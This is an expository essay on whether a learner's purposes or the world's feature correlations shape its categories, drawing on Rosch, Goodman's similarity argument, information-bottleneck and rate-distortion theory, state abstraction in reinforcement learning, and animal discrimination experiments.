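# How Relevance to the Learner Shapes Categories, and How New Purposes Create New Ones

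## The claim, its rivals and the terms needed to test it

Categorization is the treatment of different things as equivalent. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, counted it among the most basic functions of all organisms, because the world contains a practically infinite number of things that an organism could tell apart. People have long disagreed about where categories come from. On one account, a learner's purposes determine which differences it learns and keeps, so its categories should change when its purposes do. On the rival account, features such as feathers and wings already occur together in the world, and learners find these clusters whatever their purposes. The dispute concerns animals, children and adults, and now also artificial neural networks, which engineers train on a reward or some other measure of success.

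Corter and Gluck (1992) noted two familiar reasons why categories matter to an organism. Categories often have functional significance for it, and they let it store information efficiently. Functional significance suggests that purposes come first, while efficient storage suggests that structure does. Corter and Gluck tried to connect the two reasons, so the two views may be compatible.

An invented example helps to define the terms. Eight kinds of berry grow in a wood. Each is red or yellow, smooth or rough, and large or small, and all eight combinations are equally common. Smooth berries are good to eat and rough ones make people ill. Only red berries dye cloth. Size affects neither use. A forager who wants food therefore needs to check only texture, and a dyer only colour.

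Colour, skin and size are *dimensions*, the ways in which the berries vary. A *distinction* is a difference between things that a learner treats, or could treat, differently. A *category* is a set of things that a learner treats as equivalent for some purpose. The forager and the dyer each sort the berries into two categories of four kinds, but their categories cut across each other. A red, rough berry, for example, is useful to the dyer and dangerous to the forager. The *criterion of relevance* is whatever determines which differences matter to a learner. Here it is the need for food or dye. In other settings it could be a reward, a task or the need to make oneself understood, and it need not be a conscious aim. For a neural network it is the training objective, the quantity that training increases or reduces.

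### Purposes first

On the relevance-first view, purposes decide which distinctions a learner makes and keeps. In its strong form, a learner acquires only distinctions that matter. A forager who has picked berries by their skin for ten years should have learned nothing about their colour, and one clear case of someone learning a distinction that doesn't matter would refute this form. In the weak form, learners pay more attention to differences that matter and come to discriminate them more finely. The forager may well know that some berries are red, but she should be quicker and more exact when judging their skin. The weak form is harder to refute, and testing it requires a comparison, either with the same person's grasp of an irrelevant dimension or with someone who has a different purpose.

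William James gave the classic statement of the claim in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). While he was writing, he had to think of the paper in front of him as a surface to write on. If he had wanted a fire and had nothing else to burn, he would have had to think of it as fuel. It was also thin, American, eight inches by ten, and so on without end. James held that none of these descriptions was the true one and that "the only meaning of essence is teleological", that is, relative to an end. For him, the essence of a thing is the property that matters so much to someone's interests that he can neglect the rest. To an army commissary a man is someone who eats so many pounds a day, and to a chair-maker he is a certain shape. Names like "paper" seem to capture what a thing really is only because the property they refer to is so often useful.

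This claim is about how a person conceives of a thing at a given moment. James did not think that a writer loses the ability to see that paper burns. He also relied on structure more than the famous passage suggests. A few pages later he imagined a world in which general properties were all independent of each other, and he concluded that nobody could reason in it, since picking out one property would give no clue to any other. In the actual world some properties "hunt in couples". A person's purpose determines which property they pick out, but picking it out helps only because it reliably goes with something else, as smooth skin goes with being edible.

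Roger Brown (1958), in *How Shall a Thing Be Called?*, applied a similar idea to the names that adults give things when they talk to children. The dime in his pocket could also be called money, a metal object or a particular 1952 dime with its own scratches, but adults nearly always call it a dime or money. Brown argued that the most common name for a thing is at "the level of usual utility". In a shop, dimes are interchangeable with each other but not with nickels, so the name groups dimes together and excludes nickels. A preference for short, common words doesn't explain why people call a pineapple "pineapple", since "fruit" is shorter and more frequent. The useful name also depends on who is speaking and why. A family calls its own dog Prince, though other people call him a dog, and when the family gets a chair that a child must not sit on, they start calling it "the new chair".

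Brown acknowledged that a child who had never heard the names of coins might still sort them correctly, because the mint makes dimes differ from nickels in size, weight and hue far more than dimes differ from one another. The child might also sort them into shiny and dingy piles instead. For dogs, flowers and insects, Brown thought, perception does not lead everyone to a single scheme, so the names must be the child's main clue.

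### Structure first

Rosch and her colleagues rejected the idea that a child's surroundings form a continuum on which the child learns to impose a grid of names. They argued that this would be reasonable only if every attribute occurred equally often with every other. That is true of the wood with the eight berries but not of most of the world, where creatures with feathers have wings more often than creatures with fur do. On the structure-first view, features come in correlated bundles with gaps between them, and categories mainly follow the gaps, whatever the learner wants.

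The bundles stand out most at one level of generality, the *basic level*, which is also the level at which people most readily name things: "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". Rosch and colleagues explained it with a measure that they called cue validity. The validity of an attribute *a* for a category *c* is the probability that a thing belongs to *c* given that it has *a*. For the category as a whole, one adds these up over its attributes:

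V(*c*) = Σ P(*c* | *a*)

Pieces of furniture have few attributes in common, so the sum for "furniture" has few terms. Kitchen chairs share many attributes, but living-room chairs have them too, so each is a poor sign that something is a kitchen chair. Chairs share many attributes that are also good signs of a chair, so "chair" has the highest total. The total can exceed one, so it is not a probability. If it were, the widest category would always score highest, since anything that is a chair is also furniture.

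To find out whether such a level exists, Rosch and colleagues asked 200 students to list the attributes of things named at three levels of generality. They counted an attribute if at least six of the twenty people who saw a name wrote it down, and seven other students then checked the lists. Furniture had no common attributes, its basic-level members (chair, table, lamp) had an average of 7.0, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chair had 7.8, so nearly all the gain came between furniture and the basic level. The pattern was the same when other students described the movements they make when they use each object. Furniture had one movement in common, the basic level had 11.7, and the level below it had 12.3.

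Rosch took purposes into account. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), she wrote that an organism gains nothing by telling things apart when the difference is irrelevant to its purposes at hand. She and her colleagues had already allowed that people ignore some of the structure in the world and exaggerate the rest. On their account, though, people cannot supply correlations where there are none. The forager looks like a counterexample, since colour, skin and size are uncorrelated in the wood and she still has useful categories. A defender of Rosch can answer that skin correlates with edibility, but edibility counts as an attribute because somebody wants to eat.

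Rosch came to worry about this herself. She had at first thought of attributes as simply there in the world, but began to doubt this when she looked again at what her subjects had written. "Seat" seemed to mean little to anyone who did not already know what a chair was. A piano is "large" only for a piece of furniture. "You eat on it", said of a table, depends on knowing what people do with tables. She also granted that a customer in a furniture shop will think and speak of chairs in more specific terms than "chair". She replied that the basic level is the one that suits most of the situations in which an object appears, which is very close to Brown's usual utility.

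So the pure structure-first view is somewhat stronger than anything Rosch defended. Her theory was also about the categories that a culture has and codes in its language, and she warned against reading it as an account of how children develop categories or how adults process them. The pure view is still a useful rival because its predictions sometimes differ from those of the relevance view. In a second wood, where the red berries are nearly always smooth and large and the yellow ones rough and small, the forager and the dyer will sort the berries almost identically, and their behaviour will fit both views. The predictions differ where a purpose requires grouping things that belong to different bundles of features, or where the bundles are obvious but nobody has any use for them. Each view may also be right about different categories. Medin, Lynch and Solomon (2000), in *Are There Kinds of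 Concepts?*, raised the possibility that categories made to serve goals differ fundamentally from those of natural objects.

### Three ways to lose a distinction

If relevance sustains distinctions, some of them should fade when they stop mattering. But "losing" a distinction can mean different things, some much more surprising than others.

The forager may see colour well but not use it. If so, a change of payoff is enough to show that she sees it. When someone offers her money for red berries, she fills a basket with them at once.

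Or she may have stopped attending to colour. The difference still reaches her eyes, but she does not notice it and is slow to learn from it. A transfer test can reveal this. The tester gives her a new task in which colour decides the right answer, without telling her so, and compares her with a newcomer who has never sorted berries. If she takes longer to catch on but then does just as well, or if the handicap disappears once someone tells her to look at the colour, the cause was inattention to colour.

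The most drastic possibility is that she can no longer make the distinction. To establish that, a researcher would have to show her pairs of berries that differ only in colour, tell her what to look for, pay her for correct answers and give her time and practice. Inability would be the natural conclusion only if she still did worse than the newcomer.

Psychologists use the term *acquired distinctiveness* when a difference becomes easier to detect or learn about after it has mattered to the learner. *Acquired equivalence* is the opposite change. After things have had the same consequence, they become harder to tell apart, or the learner applies what they find out about one to the others. Researchers often measure these changes with a same-different test, in which two patterns appear briefly, one after the other, and the person judges whether they were the same. A low score can result from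 how the person directed their attention as well as from an inability to tell the patterns apart.

George and Oltean (2019), in *Disentangling the effects of attentional weighting and associative mediation in perceptual learning*, designed experiments to test two explanations for such changes. One was attentional weighting, which is how much each dimension counts when a person compares two things. The other goes back to James, who suggested that claret and burgundy become easier to tell apart because each taste calls up its own name, and the names differ more than the flavours do. Like the berries, the patterns in the first experiment varied on three two-valued dimensions. In berry terms, red smooth and yellow rough ones went into one category, red rough and yellow smooth ones went into the other, and size was irrelevant. A red smooth berry and a yellow rough one therefore differ on both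 relevant dimensions but share a category. People should find them easier to tell apart than two berries that differ only in colour and size if attentional weighting is responsible, but harder if the shared label is. The three experiments produced evidence for attention and none for labels. That is a reason to follow up any poor same-different score with instructions and practice before concluding that someone has lost the ability.

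Vocabulary is an even worse guide. Brown pointed out that people may treat things differently without having separate words for them. For infants, who have no words yet, *Conceptual organization*, by Medin and Waxman, describes a novelty-preference task. An experimenter hands a baby four toys from one category, then offers another toy from that category alongside one from a new category. A preference for the toy from the new category shows that the baby has made the distinction. If the baby shows no preference, that is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, since a baby can notice a difference and not care about it.

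### What each kind of evidence can show

Any test of the relevance-first view needs a criterion of relevance that is independent of the categories themselves. Otherwise no evidence could count against the view, because one could always suppose that whatever a person distinguishes mattered to her somehow.

Experiments meet this condition best. An experimenter could take forty people who have never seen the berries, randomly assign half to be paid for sorting by skin and half for sorting by colour, and show everyone the same berries equally often. If the groups then differ reliably in how well they discriminate colour, the purpose caused the difference. A third group that only looks at the berries would show how much people pick up through unsupervised learning, which is learning from exposure without reward, labels or correction. Work with animals allows similar control over rewards. However,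 artificial stimuli usually lack the correlations between features found in real objects, an objection Rosch and colleagues raised against earlier laboratory research. Such experiments can show that purposes shape categories when there is no structure to follow, which is the easy case for the relevance-first view.

Formal theory can establish which distinctions a learner with a given purpose should keep, but not whether any learner keeps them. Brain recordings can show that cells respond differently to two things even when the animal behaves the same way towards both. An engineer can change a neural network's training objective, hold everything else fixed and inspect the representation, the pattern of activity that stands for an input. This does not establish whether brains work the same way. Studies of children show which words come first, but adults largely choose those words, as Brown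 stressed. Documented cases can show a new category following a new purpose in real life, but they do not control for other changes at the time.

Comparisons between groups are the hardest to interpret, because people with different purposes nearly always have different experience too. A former airplane mechanic in the studies by Rosch and colleagues could list far more attributes of airplanes than the other participants, and he pictured airplanes from below, with their engines. His work required those distinctions, but it had also given him long practice in looking at engines. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts name things in their own field at the level below the basic one as often as at the basic level. They attributed this to knowledge of the field, but people usually acquire that knowledge because they need it.

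Groups can differ in more than purpose and experience. Based on anthropological work, Rosch and colleagues expected maple and trout to be basic, but for their students the basic level turned out to be tree and fish. Medin and Waxman suggest several possible reasons: city-dwelling students know less about nature than people in farming societies, fewer species may live around them, and psychologists had relied on perceptual tasks where anthropologists relied on naming. The choice of measure clearly matters. When Medin and his co-workers asked American students how far a property of one kind of bird or tree was likely to extend to others, the students favoured the narrower level that the anthropologists had picked out. Comparing tree experts who do different jobs removes some of these confounds, since all of them know trees well.

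## Theory: which distinctions a learner with a purpose should keep

Any two things are alike in some respects and different in others, so a learner who groups things by likeness still needs something, such as a purpose, to determine which respects count. Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argued that counting shared properties cannot settle this, because every pair of things shares the same number of them. Grouping by likeness therefore does not by itself support the structure-first view, even though likeness looks like a fact about the things themselves.

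The argument is easy to check on the eight kinds of berry. Let a predicate be anything that one can say truly or falsely of a kind, including odd things like "red and smooth, or else small". Two predicates count as one if they are true of exactly the same kinds, so each predicate amounts to a list of kinds. To make a list, one goes through the eight kinds and answers yes or no for each, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible lists. Now take two kinds, say the red, smooth, large one and the yellow, rough, small one, and count the lists that include both. Two answers have to be yes and the other six are free, so there are 2⁶ = 64. The calculation comes out the same for any two kinds. A red, smooth, large berry and a red, smooth, small one also share 64 predicates, so by this count they are no more alike than two berries that differ in colour, skin and size. (Goodman's total would be 255, because he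 left out the empty list.)

Satosi Watanabe called the general result the theorem of the ugly duckling. He wrote in 1969 that if similarity means counting shared predicates, an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, calls this conclusion "barely believable" and looks for the faulty assumption. He points out that the argument works even when the number of properties is finite, as it is for the berries, although many philosophers have blamed the infinite number of properties that things have.

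If we count only red, yellow, smooth, rough, large and small as real properties, and exclude ones like "red and smooth, or else small", then two berries that differ only in size share two properties, and two that differ in everything share none. But the choice of these six needs a defence. Imagine people who have words for colour but none for skin or size. They call a berry "matched" if it is red and smooth or yellow and rough, and "fitting" if it is red and large or yellow and small. Their three distinctions identify all eight kinds of berry just as well as ours do. For them, a red, smooth, large berry and a yellow, rough, small one differ only in colour, since both are matched and both are fitting. A yellow, smooth, large berry is neither, so for them it differs from the red, smooth, large one in all three respects, while for us it differs only in colour. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe,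 1986) proves a theorem that covers both Watanabe's duckling and Goodman's "grue", an invented colour word that applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise.

Banning complicated predicates is difficult. The philosopher David Armstrong allowed properties formed with "and" but none formed with "or" or "not". Blumson argues that this rule leaves each thing with at most one property, so any two different things have zero resemblance. Blumson's solution is to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are.

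Weights solve the problem for the berries. Suppose that each of the six simple predicates counts ten times and the other 250 count once. Two kinds then have a similarity score of 82 if they differ on one dimension, 73 if they differ on two, and 64 if they differ on all three. If only "smooth" and "rough" count ten times, any two kinds with the same skin score 73 and any two with different skins score 64. These scores reflect the similarity that matters to someone looking for food. A dyer would put the extra weight on "red" and "yellow" instead.

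Goodman considered weighting too, but he thought importance was "a highly volatile matter, varying with every shift of context and interest". At an airport check-in, an onlooker may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. He also imagined three glasses, the first containing water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of red dye. The first two look most alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

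### Where the weights could come from

The theorem shows that a learner needs weights, but not that the weights have to come from the learner's current purposes. They could come from at least three other sources.

One is evolution. Quine (1969) agreed that counting shared properties can't show how similar two things are, since any two things belong together in any number of sets. But in a passage that Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he described a sense of similarity as one of our "animal endowments". He thought it was presumably a product of natural selection in so far as it fits the regularities of nature and leads us to expect the right things. An infant born with such a sense could find two red berries more alike than two "matched" ones before it wanted berries for anything.

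Inherited weights probably reflect what mattered to our ancestors, but that does not defend the relevance-first view, which is about what the learner itself is trying to do. If inherited weights alone determined a person's categories, those categories would stay the same when her purposes changed. Quine did not think they did, since he said in the same passage that a person's sense of similarity develops and "even turns multiple as one matures". In a note that Hubálek (2025) quotes, he also wrote that natural selection "dissolves realism and idealism into each other". That seems a fair description of a standard that belongs to the learner but succeeds only because of regularities in the world.

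Perception is another candidate. The forager can see at a glance that a berry is red, but she has to check both its colour and its skin to tell whether it is "matched". Goodman partly accepted this kind of answer. He allowed that when several laboratory methods of comparing hues or pitches produce nearly the same map, closeness on the map is a good measure of similarity under laboratory conditions. But he doubted that anyone could extend the measure to ordinary conditions, and he asked whether middle C might be more like high C than like a note much nearer to it. Even with a reliable scale for each quality, one would still have to decide how much weight to give a difference in colour relative to a difference in skin, and the forager and the dyer disagree about that.

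The last candidate is simplicity. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) treats each predicate as a computer program that outputs the set of things the predicate is true of. A program of length |*p*| gets the weight *e*^(−β|*p*|), where β controls how strongly the measure favours short programs. When β is very large, only the shortest programs matter, and two things are similar if a short program can produce one from the other. When β is zero, every predicate has the same weight and the ugly duckling result holds again. "Red" presumably takes a shorter program than "red and smooth, or yellow and rough", so it gets more weight even if the learner has no goal.

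However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. If "matched" is built into the language and "smooth" isn't, then "smooth" takes a longer program, which has to define it as "red and matched, or yellow and unmatched". Switching between general-purpose languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount. That hardly matters for very long descriptions, but for descriptions of eight berries it could easily change which one is shorter.

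Each of these replies has some merit, and together they may well explain why people start with colour, skin and size rather than stranger features. But none of them explains why a forager should favour skin over colour when both are easy to perceive and simple to describe, and were equally familiar to her ancestors.

The structure-first view can also appeal to how common each kind is, which requires no weights. In the original wood, which we can call the mixed wood, all eight kinds of berry are equally common. In the other, the clustered wood, nearly all the berries are either red, smooth and large or yellow, rough and small. Those two kinds make up nearly all the berries there whatever vocabulary we use. Watanabe's theorem doesn't take this into account because it counts kinds, however rare. But vocabulary still affects which common kind a rare berry resembles more. In our terms, a rare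 yellow, smooth, large berry shares two features with the common red kind and one with the common yellow kind. In terms of "matched" and "fitting", it shares none with the red kind and one with the yellow.

### When a distinction is worth its cost

Weights rank differences by importance, but they do not determine how many distinctions to keep. A learner has reason to drop some, because distinctions take up memory and slow down learning. A forager who treats the eight kinds separately has to taste all eight to know which are edible. If she groups them by skin, she needs to taste only one smooth berry and one rough one, and she can apply what she learns to kinds she has never tried.

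Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this advantage using the children's game of hot and cold. An agent searches an infinite grid for a hidden goal, observing only whether its last step took it closer ("warm") or further away ("cold"). It needs to distinguish just eight directions of movement to reach the goal in nearly the shortest time. During training it starts within three steps of the goal, and in the test it starts further out. An agent that learned a separate response for every position or history would keep encountering new ones, whereas the eight directions work at any distance. Mustakim and Lehnert prove an upper limit on how much an agent loses in the harder task and show how fewer abstract states can lower that limit. The limit does not establish how much any particular agent would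 gain.

Information theory can measure both the benefits and the drawbacks of keeping a distinction in one unit, the bit. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally common kinds takes three such questions, or three bits. The *mutual information* between two things X and T, written I(X;T), is the average number of bits that one provides about the other.

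Naftali Tishby and his colleagues introduced the *information bottleneck* in 1999. Let X be the berry, T the category that the learner stores, and Y whatever the learner wants to know. The learner should assign berries to categories in the way that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The formula penalizes the first term, how much detail about the berry the category preserves, and rewards the second, how much the category reveals about Y. The number β is how many bits of storage the learner would use, at most, to gain one bit of information about Y.

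For the forager, Y is whether the berry is edible. If she puts all the berries in one category, the total is 0. Sorting them by skin takes one bit and provides one bit about edibility, so the total is 1 − β. Sorting by colour also takes one bit but provides none about edibility, so the total is 1. Keeping all eight kinds apart takes three bits and still provides only one about edibility, so the total is 3 − β. She should sort by skin when β is above 1 and keep a single category when it is below 1. She should not keep track of colour or size in either case.

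*Rate-distortion theory*, which comes from Claude Shannon, replaces the benefit with a penalty for each kind of mistake. The learner minimises I(X;T) plus β times the average penalty. This makes it possible to say that some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that a mistake about skin costs four units, a mistake about colour costs one and a mistake about size costs nothing. Let β be 1, so that avoiding one unit of penalty is worth one bit. A learner in the mixed wood can record each dimension as accurately or as sloppily as it likes. For a dimension where mistakes cost *c* units, the best error rate turns out to be

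1 / (1 + 2^*c*)

The ideal learner is therefore wrong about skin one time in 17, about colour one time in three, and about size half the time, which is no better than guessing. It uses about 0.68 bits on skin, 0.08 on colour and none on size.

This is close to the weak form of the relevance-first view. The strong form, which rules out learning anything irrelevant, follows only for dimensions where mistakes do no harm, and only if every bit of information kept uses scarce memory or effort. A forager with memory to spare, or one who can't help seeing colour when she looks at the skin, has no reason to discard colour.

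To use either theory, someone must also specify the purpose. The information bottleneck represents it as the variable Y, and rate-distortion theory represents it as the penalties. If Y changes from edibility to dye, the same formula gives categories based on colour.

### Grouping situations when actions have consequences

So far the forager has judged one berry at a time. An agent whose actions affect what happens next has to group whole situations and consider where they lead. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, usually describe an agent that takes an action *a* in a state *s*, receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step of delay. A *state abstraction* groups states that the agent treats as the same when choosing what to do.

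*Bisimulation* is a strict standard for such groupings. It puts two states *s* and *t* in the same class if two conditions hold for every action *a* and every class C:

*r*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*t*, *a*)

Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *t*, *a*), adding up over the states *s′* in C

In words, each action must bring the same immediate reward from both states and the same chance of ending up in each class. This definition refers to the classes it defines, but one can find them simply by grouping states with the same rewards, then repeatedly splitting any group whose members have different chances of leading to the other groups, until no more splits are needed. If the agent gets rewards only for food, and the colour of one berry has no effect on which berry comes next, holding a red smooth berry and holding a yellow smooth berry belong in the same class.

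*Value equivalence* is a looser standard than bisimulation. A state's value is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted. Value equivalence only requires grouped states to have similar values, while bisimulation preserves rewards and the probabilities of what comes next (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026, *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*). Bisimilar states always have the same value, so exact value equivalence merges all the states that bisimulation merges, and sometimes more.

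Suppose a forager can take one of two paths. The north path always leads to a bush with five berries. The south path leads half the time to a bush with ten and half the time to a bare one. If each berry is worth one unit of reward, being on either path has the same value, so value equivalence merges the two states. Bisimulation keeps them apart because they lead to different bushes with different probabilities.

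The merger does no harm as long as the forager wants as many berries as possible on average. But suppose one evening she needs at least four berries to survive. The north path is now safe, and the south path has a 50% chance of killing her. She can't choose between them if she has remembered only the values, but she can work out which is safe if she has kept the bisimulation classes, because they preserve the probability of every sequence of rewards. The classes still wouldn't help her find dye, because colour never affected her rewards and so she dropped it under both standards.

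Grouping by the total alone can even interfere with the original goal. Two forks in a path have the same value if the good bush is on the left at one and on the right at the other, but a forager who merged them would not know which way to turn. Comparing the value of each action separately avoids this mistake. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) offers another solution, which is to group pairs of states and actions. In its walking example, "advance the free leg" can be a single abstract action, even though the leg that moves depends on which one is on the ground.

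Exact bisimulation is all or nothing, since the smallest difference in reward is enough to keep two states apart. To compare states by degree, researchers use a distance

|*r*(*s*, *a*) − *r*(*s′*, *a′*)| + γW

Here W measures how far the probabilities of the next states would have to shift to turn one set into the other. Rosas uses distances of this kind as the penalty in a rate-distortion problem. A small β gives a few coarse groups, and a large β gives finer ones. If each state must go into one definite group and the penalty must be zero, the result is bisimulation again.

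Rosas also proposes a rule for when to add distinctions. He proves that the error in an agent's estimates of value is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

Learning error comes from what the agent has yet to learn with its present categories, and more practice reduces it. Abstraction error comes from the coarseness of those categories and remains however much the agent practices with them. The agent should therefore start with coarse categories and refine them once the learning error falls below the abstraction error. In small simulated control problems, Rosas got nearly optimal performance while discarding much of the information about states and actions. The rule suggests that the forager should begin with the distinction that affects her rewards most and add others only when she has learned what she can from it.

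### One goal, several goals

A forager who wants only food needs two classes of berry, smooth and rough, which take one bit to distinguish if all the kinds are equally common. If she also wants dye, she needs four classes and two bits, because she has to tell red from yellow among both the smooth berries and the rough ones. If someone then offers to buy large berries as beads, she needs all eight classes and three bits.

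Suppose she never took up dyeing and kept only the food classes. Half of the smooth berries are red and so are half of the rough ones, so knowing a berry's class doesn't help her guess its colour. If each bush bears one kind and she remembers the bushes only as good or bad to eat from, she will be right half the time when a dyer asks whether a certain bush has red berries. She can still see the colour when she gets to the bush, but she has no record of it.

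In general, a learner with several goals needs the *common refinement* of the groupings that serve each goal. This puts two things in the same class exactly when every goal requires the learner to treat them alike. If *g*ᵢ(*x*) is what goal *i* requires the learner to do with *x*, then *x* and *y* belong together exactly when *g*ᵢ(*x*) = *g*ᵢ(*y*) for every *i*. Any grouping that serves all the goals has to separate two things whenever at least one goal requires the learner to treat them differently, and the common refinement separates nothing else, so no coarser grouping will serve them all.

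Every yes-or-no goal that depends on the kind of berry corresponds to one of the 256 predicates, since the goal amounts to a list of the kinds to pick. With two classes the forager can serve 2² = 4 of these goals, including the trivial ones of picking everything and picking nothing. With four classes she can serve 2⁴ = 16, and with eight she can serve all 256. Three goals are therefore enough to prepare her for every other one. Nobody could work out from her eight classes which goals she started with, because a person who cared about red, "matched" and "fitting" berries would end up with the same eight. Both people would seem to have recorded the kinds of berry in the wood without any goal in mind.

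Recording everything is still different from finding clusters, which become useful when features are correlated and memory is limited. Suppose that out of every 600 berries in the clustered wood, 294 are red, smooth and large, 294 are yellow, rough and small, and two are of each of the other six kinds. Each set of goals still requires the same number of classes, but keeping them takes much less memory because most of them are hardly ever needed.

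| Goals | Classes needed | Bits in the mixed wood | Bits in the clustered wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Food and dye | 4 | 2 | 1.10 |
| Food, dye and beads | 8 | 3 | 1.17 |

Here a forager who kept only the food classes can now predict dye better than chance. If she guesses that smooth berries are red and rough ones yellow, she will be right about 592 of the 600.

Now suppose she has all three goals, cares about them equally, and has room for only two classes. If she sorts by skin, she makes no mistakes about food, eight about colour and eight about size, or 16 in total. If she instead puts each berry with whichever of the two common kinds it shares more features with, she makes four mistakes each about food, colour and size, or 12 in total. No other division into two classes does better. These are the categories one would expect on the structure-first view. They follow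 overall resemblance to the common kinds and don't exactly fit any one of her goals, but she arrives at them by trying to serve all three.

In the mixed wood, too, she does best by choosing two opposite kinds and grouping every berry with the one it resembles more. She will then be right about each dimension three times out of four. All four pairs of opposite kinds work equally well there, but in the clustered wood one pair is clearly best. Her goals and limited memory make two broad categories worth having, and the correlations determine which two.

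### Where the two views still disagree

The common refinement reconciles the views for a learner that has many goals and encounters correlated features. Such a learner's categories will follow the structure of the world because of its purposes, so no one can tell from the categories alone which view is right.

The views still disagree about clusters that nobody needs. Suppose that half the bushes have ridged stems, pale seeds and spotted leaves, the other half have none of these, and the difference matters to no one. The common refinement leaves this difference out, however obvious it is, whereas the structure-first view predicts that people will learn it. A defender of the relevance-first view could say that people might need the difference one day, or that they want to predict what they will see. But if Y in the information bottleneck is everything observable about the bushes, the recommended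 categories will follow whatever structure there is, and the two views become the same. A test of the two views therefore needs an independent criterion of relevance.

They also differ on goals that cut across the clusters. Suppose that in the clustered wood only red, rough berries cure a certain fever, and there are only four of them in every 600 berries. Sorting by overall resemblance puts the two large ones with the common red kind and the two small ones with the common yellow kind, so neither category is much use for finding the cure. Under rate-distortion theory, the learner should keep a separate class for the four if missing a cure is harmful enough to outweigh its rarity. If people in this position keep sorting by resemblance despite plenty of practice and high stakes, that would be evidence against the relevance-first view.

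Two people with the same goals can differ in their priorities. If both gather food and dye, but one depends on the food and the other on the dye, the common refinement gives them the same four classes. But if their memory is limited, the first should judge skin more accurately, and the second colour. If they have seen the same berries equally often, the structure-first view gives no reason to expect this difference.

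Giving up a goal is a less reliable test. When the forager stops dyeing, she should drop the colour distinction only if none of her other goals depends on it and keeping it has some disadvantage. Someone with many goals will often have another use for the distinction, so she may keep it after giving up the purpose she first learned it for.

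## Conditioning experiments with animals

An experimenter controls what matters to a rat or pigeon in an experiment. If she puts food behind the black door and never behind the white one, brightness matters and the width of the doorway doesn't. Psychologists have used this control to test whether relevance changes the distinctions an animal learns, and whether it can create categories that aren't based on appearance.

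The earliest theory mostly ruled out the first kind of change. Pearce and Bouton trace theories of associative learning in animals back to Thorndike, who proposed in 1898 that reward connects a stimulus to a response. On that account, a rat trained to enter black alleys learns to connect black with entering. It learns nothing about brightness in general, so the training should not help it in a task that needs a different response.

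### Carrying a distinction into a new task

Douglas Lawrence (1949), in *Acquired Distinctiveness of Cues*, tested this with rats. In the first stage, each rat chose between two alleys side by side. For some rats, one alley was black and the other white, and the food was always in the alley of one colour, whichever side it was on. Other rats had to choose by a different cue, such as the width of the alley. In the second stage, the arms of a T-shaped maze were both black on some trials and both white on others. To get food, the rat had to turn one way when the arms were black and the other way when they were white.

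A habit of approaching black doesn't help in the second task, because either both sides are black or neither is. Rats that had used brightness in the first task still learned the second faster than rats that had used something else. Lawrence concluded that black and white had become more distinctive to them. The term "acquired distinctiveness" comes from the title of his paper.

However, a rat could show this transfer without perceiving brightness any differently. It could have solved the first task by always looking at the left alley, entering if it was black and crossing to the other if it was white. In the T-maze, this habit takes the rat left when both arms are black and right when both are white. If the experimenter has set the opposite rule, the rat only has to start by looking right, and the same habit leads it to the correct arm every time.

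Geoffrey Hall, who began studying these questions in the 1960s, had found a similar problem with another effect. Rats with extra practice on a discrimination sometimes learn its reversal more quickly. Some psychologists thought the practice increased attention to the relevant dimension, but Hall found that it could also help rats with a later task that used quite different stimuli, which suggested that they had learned a general strategy for responding.

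Comparing shifts within a dimension to shifts between dimensions avoids some of these difficulties. Mackintosh and Little (1969), in *Intradimensional and Extradimensional Shift Learning by Pigeons*, first showed pigeons lines that were red or yellow, and vertical or horizontal. Colour signalled food for some birds and orientation for others. Then the experimenters replaced the colours with blue and green and the orientations with two diagonals. Birds that could keep using the same dimension learned the new task faster than birds that had to switch to the other one.

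No bird had a habit of pecking at blue or at a diagonal line, so what carried over must have been more general, such as a tendency to attend to colour. The comparison does not show whether the birds had learned to attend to the relevant dimension, to ignore the irrelevant one, or both. The birds that had to switch learned more slowly, but they did learn, so none of them had lost a distinction completely.

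### Differences that animals ignore

The strong form of the relevance-first view implies that animals should not respond to differences that have never mattered to them. Pigeons sometimes behave this way. *Attention & Categorization*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment in which Jenkins and Harrison rewarded one group of pigeons for pecking whenever the lights and a 1000 Hz tone came on together. When later tested with tones from 300 to 3500 Hz, these birds pecked equally during all of them. A second group had earned food during the 1000 Hz tone but not during a 950 Hz tone. In the test, these birds pecked mostly during tones close to 1000 Hz.

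Pigeons rewarded for pecking at one colour peck less at others, even without training to tell the colours apart. They might have learned to distinguish colours before they came to the laboratory, so Riley and Leuin raised birds in light of a single wavelength, 589 nanometres, and trained them to peck at a disc lit the same way. The birds still pecked more at a 569-nanometre disc than at a 550-nanometre one. When other researchers raised birds with only one sound, the birds responded equally to different pitches. Birds therefore seem to inherit some sensitivity to differences in colour, much as Quine supposed, but to need experience before differences in pitch become important to them.

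An animal may respond little to a cue that goes with food if another cue predicts the food better. Pearce, Esber and colleagues discuss this relative-validity effect in *The nature of discrimination learning in pigeons*. Suppose a cue X always appears with either A or B. In a true discrimination, food comes with A and X but never with B and X. In a pseudo-discrimination, food comes half the time with each pair. X goes with food half the time in both cases, yet animals respond less strongly to X alone after the true discrimination, where A and B fully predict whether food will come.

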